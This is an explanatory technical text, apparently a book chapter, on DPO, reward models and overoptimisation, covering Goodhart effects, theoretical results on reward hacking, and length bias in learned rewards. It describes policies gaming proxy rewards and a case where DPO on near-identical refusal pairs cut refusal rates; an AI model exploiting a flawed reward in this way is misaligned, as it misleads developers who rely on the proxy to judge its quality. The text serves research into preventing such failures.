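Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

This still contains $Z(x)$. But the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$:

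$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x)\Big)$$

The two $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^{*}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

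This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the network's score. Training on it resembles supervised fine-tuning, since it needs only labelled pairs, the policy and the reference model. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The push is stronger when the implicit reward favours the rejected response more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

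Rafailov et al. also proved that expressing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, excludes no reward function that matters. If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, any reward can be written this way after adding a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. DPO therefore inherits the weaknesses of the Bradley–Terry model. It has no more information than a reward model about how strongly a minority of labellers feels, and its implicit reward is still a proxy that training can overoptimise.

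In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO's. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. The dialogue experiments were a weaker test against PPO, because the only PPO model tested was a public one that never beat Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model used as the starting point for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues did not settle how well DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model.

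### How a preferred answer can become less likely

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2, making it 7.4 times as likely, and lowered that of the other response by 1. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the gap is 0.3, and the loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start.

Now suppose that the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 2 and that of the rejected response by 5. The implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.5, so the gap and the loss are the same as before. But the preferred response now has only 14 per cent of its original probability, and the probability lost by the two responses has gone to responses outside the pair.

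This can be correct. By the formula for $\pi^{*}$, a response should become less likely if its reward is below $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is at least the reference model's average reward. If a labeller chose the better of two poor answers, the best policy would give both less often. The danger is that the probability may move to some other, harmful response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO's use of the reference model, but the loss compares the trained model with the reference model only on responses in the dataset. With limited data, it does not directly penalise such a shift.

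In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". They produced it by training models on just one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" in a similar test, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to versions of "Yes" with different capitalization or spacing.

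This can happen because of how the model's last layer scores tokens. The layer stores a vector for each token, and a token's score depends on how well its vector lines up with the model's internal representation of the text so far. To raise the preferred token's score relative to the rejected one's, training moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector is a single number, −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", training moves the representation in the positive direction, which favours "No" over "Never" but favours "Yes" most of all. Whatever the two answers have in common cancels out, so the more similar they are, the less the direction of training reflects what made the preferred answer good.

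For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden vectors, the representations from which it predicts each token. If $S^{+}$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $S^{-}$ the sum over the other, the measure is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S^{+},S^{-}\rangle-\|S^{+}\|^{2}$$

In experiments with sets of 512 response pairs, training on pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

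The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as preferable. The models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the drop.

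Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made the models refuse more often than before training. Adding a supervised term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less. Meta had filtered out pairs of similar responses because its reward models learned little from them. The reason for filtering is stronger with DPO, because the model can learn the opposite of the label from such pairs. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record.

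Several variants of DPO change the implicit reward or what the loss does with it:

- SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, so that a response's length counts for less.
- IPO keeps the implicit reward but aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, instead of one that keeps growing.
- DPOP adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.
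- CPO and RPO add a supervised term on the preferred response, and CPO also drops the reference model.
- KTO applies the implicit reward to single responses labelled good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

### Whether the two routes are equivalent

In 2025, Ji and colleagues described the field as moving from PPO towards simpler methods such as DPO. A year later, Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still dominated, through PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value model. If DPO has the same optimum as PPO, using a separate reward model and reinforcement learning needs some other justification.

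In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training with and without a separate reward model leads to the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, optimisation is exact and the policy network can represent the solution. They argue that this equivalence does not hold in practice. A more general argument also supports equivalence in theory. A reward model can only lose information about the human labels, and sampling new responses from the policy cannot add any, because the reward model that scores them learned from the same labels.

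To see whether this holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained an offline and an online version with the same DPO loss, so that a difference between algorithms could not affect the result. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new preference pair. Both versions used the same settings and number of updates, but GPT-4o preferred the online policy's summaries. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

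The gap therefore cannot come from PPO itself. The choice to train a separate reward model is independent of the choice to use PPO. For example, a developer can combine a reward model and fresh samples with the DPO loss.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- Fresh samples might make the optimisation easier. But adding prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large barely helped.
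- Offline DPO might control the distance from the reference model badly, since it never checks the policy's own samples. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but earlier work had added such a check without closing the whole gap.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But online training still improved a DPO policy when all the original pairs came from a single model.

In the experiment with a single source of pairs, online training that started from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this because the reward model was only relabelling the same kind of summaries. Fresh samples seem to help more once the policy has moved away from the responses people compared.

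They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. If so, the comparisons may be enough to find a simple reward that fits them, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches all policies. As evidence, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. This fits the hypothesis, but it does not measure how complex the best policy is. They claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

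### Explicit and implicit rewards compared

Swamy and colleagues also found that explicit reward models predicted held-out human preferences better than implicit ones, and they attributed this to the same difference between judging and writing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. It proves that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ even if the model's chance of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a margin of 0.3 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, this factor is about 20. A model that solved a problem once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to recognise every solution while succeeding only about 20 times in a billion.

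They tested this on a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model correctly distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0 per cent, yet it never generated a valid route.

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the two kinds of model treat wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the whole response, which largely reflects meaning. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the response. A token can gain probability only if others lose it, so making "glad" more likely as the next word can make "happy" less likely, and rewarding one phrasing can penalise its paraphrase. For one-token responses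 and frozen representations, the researchers proved that an implicit reward model does no better than chance on responses outside its training data, whereas an explicit one can rank them correctly. They also tested fully trained models that had learned to prefer a few statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

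Realistic data produced a more mixed picture. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as both kinds of reward model, and measured how often each ranked a new pair correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
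| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did much better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models did about as well or better, and Razin and colleagues do not fully explain why. The common claim that explicit reward models generalise better is therefore too broad. It holds best for changes in wording, which matter most in online training, where the policy keeps finding new ways to phrase answers to familiar kinds of prompt. The explicit models also gave different responses more widely spaced scores, which earlier theoretical work had linked to faster reinforcement learning.

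The two papers disagree more about the reward models than about the trained policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may help explain why policies trained with reinforcement learning do better, and suggest DPO's sensitivity to wording as another cause. Both explanations could be right, and neither contradicts the proof of a shared optimum, because the proof assumes exact optimisation and real training doesn't achieve it.

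## What happens when a proxy is optimised too hard

Suppose a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reference model gives A, which is useless, with probability 0.70; B, which is good, with probability 0.29; and C, which is harmful but looks impressive, with probability 0.01. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C 1.5, so it scores only 1% of the reference model's answers wrongly.

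The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which weights each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, gives these results:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 |
| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 23% | 70% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0% | 16% | 84% | 1.42 | −0.67 | 3.61 |

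The true value peaks at 0.67, when $\beta$ is about 0.37, and drops below its starting level once $\beta$ is less than about 0.18. The proxy reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. C scores 0.5 more than B on the proxy, but training multiplies the odds of C over B by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

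This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for his 1975 work on British monetary policy. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage does not specify how much optimisation a measure can take before it fails, so researchers have had to find out by experiment.

### Measuring the decline

Following a real policy in this way would require people to judge many responses at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold reward.

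They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This still changes how likely each response is. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. If no two responses tie, selection multiplies that response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

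$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The second step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ samples. The divergence grows slowly, from 0.6 at $n = 4$ to 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$, but best-of-$n$ can still overoptimise. With the three answers above, the expected true value peaks at 0.79 when $n = 8$, and from $n = 45$ onwards it is lower than for a single sample.

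In Gao and colleagues' experiments, too, the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and rewards measured from the starting level, they fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $a$ means a larger gain, and a larger $b$ means an earlier and lower peak. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

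Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger reward models were more robust. In reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted reward models of all sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

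Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

The proxy compression hypothesis of Wang and colleagues predicts that hacking increases with optimisation and with the policy's capability. The results of Gao and colleagues support only the first prediction. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas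 might not hold for models that could. Their experiments also cannot detect errors in the gold reward, so they do not capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold reward. The improvement is smaller than the proxy reward indicates, but a higher proxy reward still means a higher expected gold reward, however strong the selection.

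Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the patterns the model learned no longer hold for them. In their interpretation, noise makes $a$ smaller than the proxy's rate of increase, and $b$ reflects failures on unfamiliar responses. Answer C is an example of extremal Goodhart, since labellers would rarely have seen a response that the reference model gives one time in a hundred.

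### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO and similar methods have the same problem, although they use no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each method. SLiC's loss stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

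Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. Under a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the results support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula.

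The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference, but in DPO the policy also provides the implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Larger reward models were more robust in both sets of experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues also examined likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses. Win rates at first improved as this probability fell, and declined only when it fell further. Because some displacement came with better summaries, it is not by itself a sign that training has gone too far.

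### Overoptimisation without training

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as a case of the winner's curse. In an auction where every bidder estimates an item's value, the winner is often the one who overestimated it most. Similarly, as best-of-n draws more samples, the highest-scoring response is more likely to be one whose reward-model score is too high.

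They state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. A simple counterexample shows that this does not hold for every bounded true reward. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its proxy reward lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is 0.21 for one sample, 0.22 for the best of two, 0.09 for the best of eight and 0.63 for the best of 100, so it changes direction at least twice. For best-of-n, the claim does hold if true quality rises with the proxy reward up to some point and falls after it. Otherwise, a developer who finds one peak cannot be sure that it is the only one.

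### What theory can guarantee

In their 2022 preprint *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom half the time, earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward.

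This illustrates their theorem that, once policies can vary continuously, every useful proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also counts policies that training may never reach, so a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. In the three-answer example, C makes the proxy hackable, yet training with $\beta$ at 0.5 more than doubles the true value.

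A KL penalty limits which policies training will favour, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this limit can fail completely. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and examines how quickly larger errors become less likely. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function of that threshold.

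Suppose the reference model's proxy reward exceeds 1,000 once in a million responses, and a million once in a trillion. A policy that exceeds 1,000 once in a thousand responses raises its average proxy reward by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.006 from the reference model. A policy that instead exceeds a million once in a million responses can gain as much, with a divergence of about 0.00001. If the tail were light, so that the reference model exceeded 1,000 with probability $e^{-1000}$, a policy that did so once in a thousand responses would have a divergence of about 1.

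Heavy-tailed errors therefore allow policies that earn an enormous proxy reward but almost always behave like the reference model. If the true value is light-tailed, such policies are no better than the reference model, whether or not the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. This second result does not apply to the three-answer example because only the harmful answer has an error, so the error is not independent of the true value, even though it is bounded and therefore light-tailed.

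The proof shows that catastrophic policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and most of their measurements suggested that the rewards had light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. Using the best string in 1 per cent of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. This failure remains a theoretical possibility for the models they tested, though future rewards might have heavier tails.

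Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in familiar behaviour. They require only that the two rewards be positively correlated when a base policy, such as the reference model, is acting. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, higher average speeds went with shorter journeys as long as cars drove much as people do. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster.

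In the three-answer example, the correlation before training is 0.86. For a policy that writes a single response, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1$$

Here $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ are the changes in the average true and proxy rewards, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference model. The theorem also assumes that the policy never gives a response that the reference model could not give. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it guarantees that the true value in the example rises by at least 0.27, and the actual rise is 0.36. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it does not guarantee any improvement. By then the chi-squared divergence,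 $\chi^2$, has risen from 1.2 to 69, but the KL divergence only from 0.49 to 3.61. The chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly to rare responses that become common because it averages the probability ratio itself, while the KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximising the expected proxy reward minus $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the example, the resulting policy gives B 93.5 per cent of the time and C 6.5 per cent, with a true value of 0.87, compared with 0.67 for the best policy under a KL penalty. However, the weight on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ depends on $r$, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which developers can only estimate. The theorem also does not guarantee that the optimal policy will improve on the reference model.

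### Penalties and early stopping

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties in a chatbot experiment, using a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. Both penalties prevented a collapse, but the gains over the reference model were small. The 0.13 difference between the penalties was less than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27). The results are for the best weight of each penalty, which the researchers chose using the true reward.

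The choice of penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses at each step barely changed the policy's choices but led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in those choices with KL divergence left the true reward at −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Using chi-squared divergence to penalise changes in the combinations of situations and actions the policy reached raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. The two ways of measuring change are equivalent for a chatbot's single reply but can differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

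Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than policies trained without one, but no higher gold reward. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

To stop training at the right time, a developer needs some measure other than the proxy reward. In DPO, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons is a good substitute. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between either measure and the quality of the summaries after controlling for model size. Developers therefore have to save several versions of the policy during training and compare them using human judgements or another trusted evaluator.

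Stopping early is easier with best-of-n, because changing $n$ requires no retraining. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold rewards and calculates the $n$ at which the expected gold reward peaks. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. In one test, they made the proxy misleading for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-n had an expected gold reward 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n.

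Khalaf and colleagues also tested reward models trained on labels from a gold reward model, and in some runs they made a quarter of those labels wrong. Tuning avoided the decline after the peak. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was to ignore it and use the reference model. The calibration depends on the quality of the gold rewards, and a strong AI judge, which they suggest as one source, can make errors.

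### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models, often trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores, which are to take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three reward models score A and B correctly but give C scores of 2.5, 1.7 and 0.3. The mean is 1.5, so training goes wrong as before. The lowest score is 0.3, which puts C below B. The variance is 0.83. Subtracting all of it from the mean gives 0.67, which also puts C below B, but subtracting half gives 1.09, and C still ranks first.

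Taking the lowest score avoids an inflated reward if at least one model does not overrate the response. If all three models gave C a score of 1.5, none of these methods would help. Ensembles should therefore work best against errors that arise by chance in training a particular model. Models trained on the same comparisons will tend to share the errors those comparisons cause, such as rewarding an agent for hiding a failure from labellers. They may also share errors on unfamiliar responses if they started from the same pretrained model. When models share an error, their close agreement could make a bad score look reliable.

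Ensembles also take more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that this holds even when developers train only a small set of added parameters for each member, and looks for an estimate of uncertainty that needs less of both and works with any trained reward model. Weight averaging also needs less than an ensemble, because it averages the parameters of several reward models to make one network. This may even out chance differences between training runs, but the network produces a single score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. Errors that all the original models share are likely to remain.

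### Limiting or renewing the reward

Developers can also limit the reward itself. If they capped the proxy reward at 1 in the three-answer example, B and C would score the same and stay in their original ratio of 29 to 1. Stronger optimisation would then raise the expected true value towards 0.93, with no decline. A cap of 1.2 would only delay the decline, so developers need to know roughly where the scores stop being reliable. A cap also prevents the reward from reflecting any real differences in quality above it.

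Capping the reward for each response rules out the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, but capping only the average reward would not. Once the average was near the cap, a policy could gain more by reducing its KL divergence, and it could do that while keeping the average reward high by very rarely producing extremely overrated responses.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses deals more directly with unfamiliar responses. Fresh comparisons fixed the Pong agent's endless volleys, and Meta collected new ones between rounds of training for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward is

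$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

At a fixed total distance, each doubling of the number of stages adds $0.69\,bd$ to the predicted gain. This prediction, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, a hundred stages that each stop at their peak would bring a hundred times the gain of one, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages.

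In this formula, retraining leaves $a$ unchanged, so it does not reduce the loss from random noise in the scores. New comparisons repeat the old mistakes if labellers still cannot see what went wrong. If shared blind spots stabilise, as Wang and colleagues expect, later stages would bring smaller gains than the first, contrary to the assumption that $a$ and $b$ stay constant.

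## How reward models come to favour length, style and flattery

Labellers can make small, repeated mistakes, such as choosing the longer of two answers slightly more often than its content deserves. A reward model can turn this slight bias into a strong preference for length, because length is easier to detect than accuracy. Training a language model on that reward can then make its answers much longer than the labellers' choices justified.

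In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length at each of these stages, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and three public datasets. The WebGPT dataset contains people's comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers from technical forums by upvotes. RLCD pairs a good reply to each message with a deliberately worse one, both written by a language model.

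| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer response wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose two answers differ only in length, and labellers pick the longer one 55.7 per cent of the time, as in the WebGPT data. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, or about 300. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it still more than doubled the average length of WebGPT answers.

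The reward models also relied on length more than the data required. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked its training pairs over several passes through the data. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the longer answer was the preferred one, and its confident mistakes nearly always favoured the longer answer. A few easy pairs may therefore have strongly influenced the scores.

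To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped outputs by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among outputs of similar length. The second figure is based on a small share of the answers, because few from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain that length did not explain rose to 15 per cent. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, perhaps because its answers were already close to the maximum length. The extra text may still have been useful, since a longer answer can contain more information.

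Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only length:

$$R(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. Language model judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack and 64 per cent on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58, 58 and 63 per cent.

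Even if these judges favour length, that cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but these won only 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons. Training on the formula without a KL penalty also did worse on both datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive.

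### Rebuilding a reward from readable parts

If length explains so much of a learned reward, a few simple features might reproduce the rest. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) built a reward by hand and checked whether it rose and fell with a gold reward, an open 34-billion-parameter reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO for up to 5,000 steps and compared the two rewards every 500 steps.

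The researchers began with a reward equal to the number of words in the response. They then multiplied this by the proportion of three-word sequences that were distinct, to discourage repetition, and by the response's similarity to the prompt, to discourage irrelevance. For questions with a constrained answer, such as how many films a series has, the final version ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer.

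| Reward | Correlation with gold reward | Average tokens | Repetition | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% |
| Length and low repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% |
| Length, low repetition and relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% |
| Separate rule for constrained questions | 0.99 | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% |

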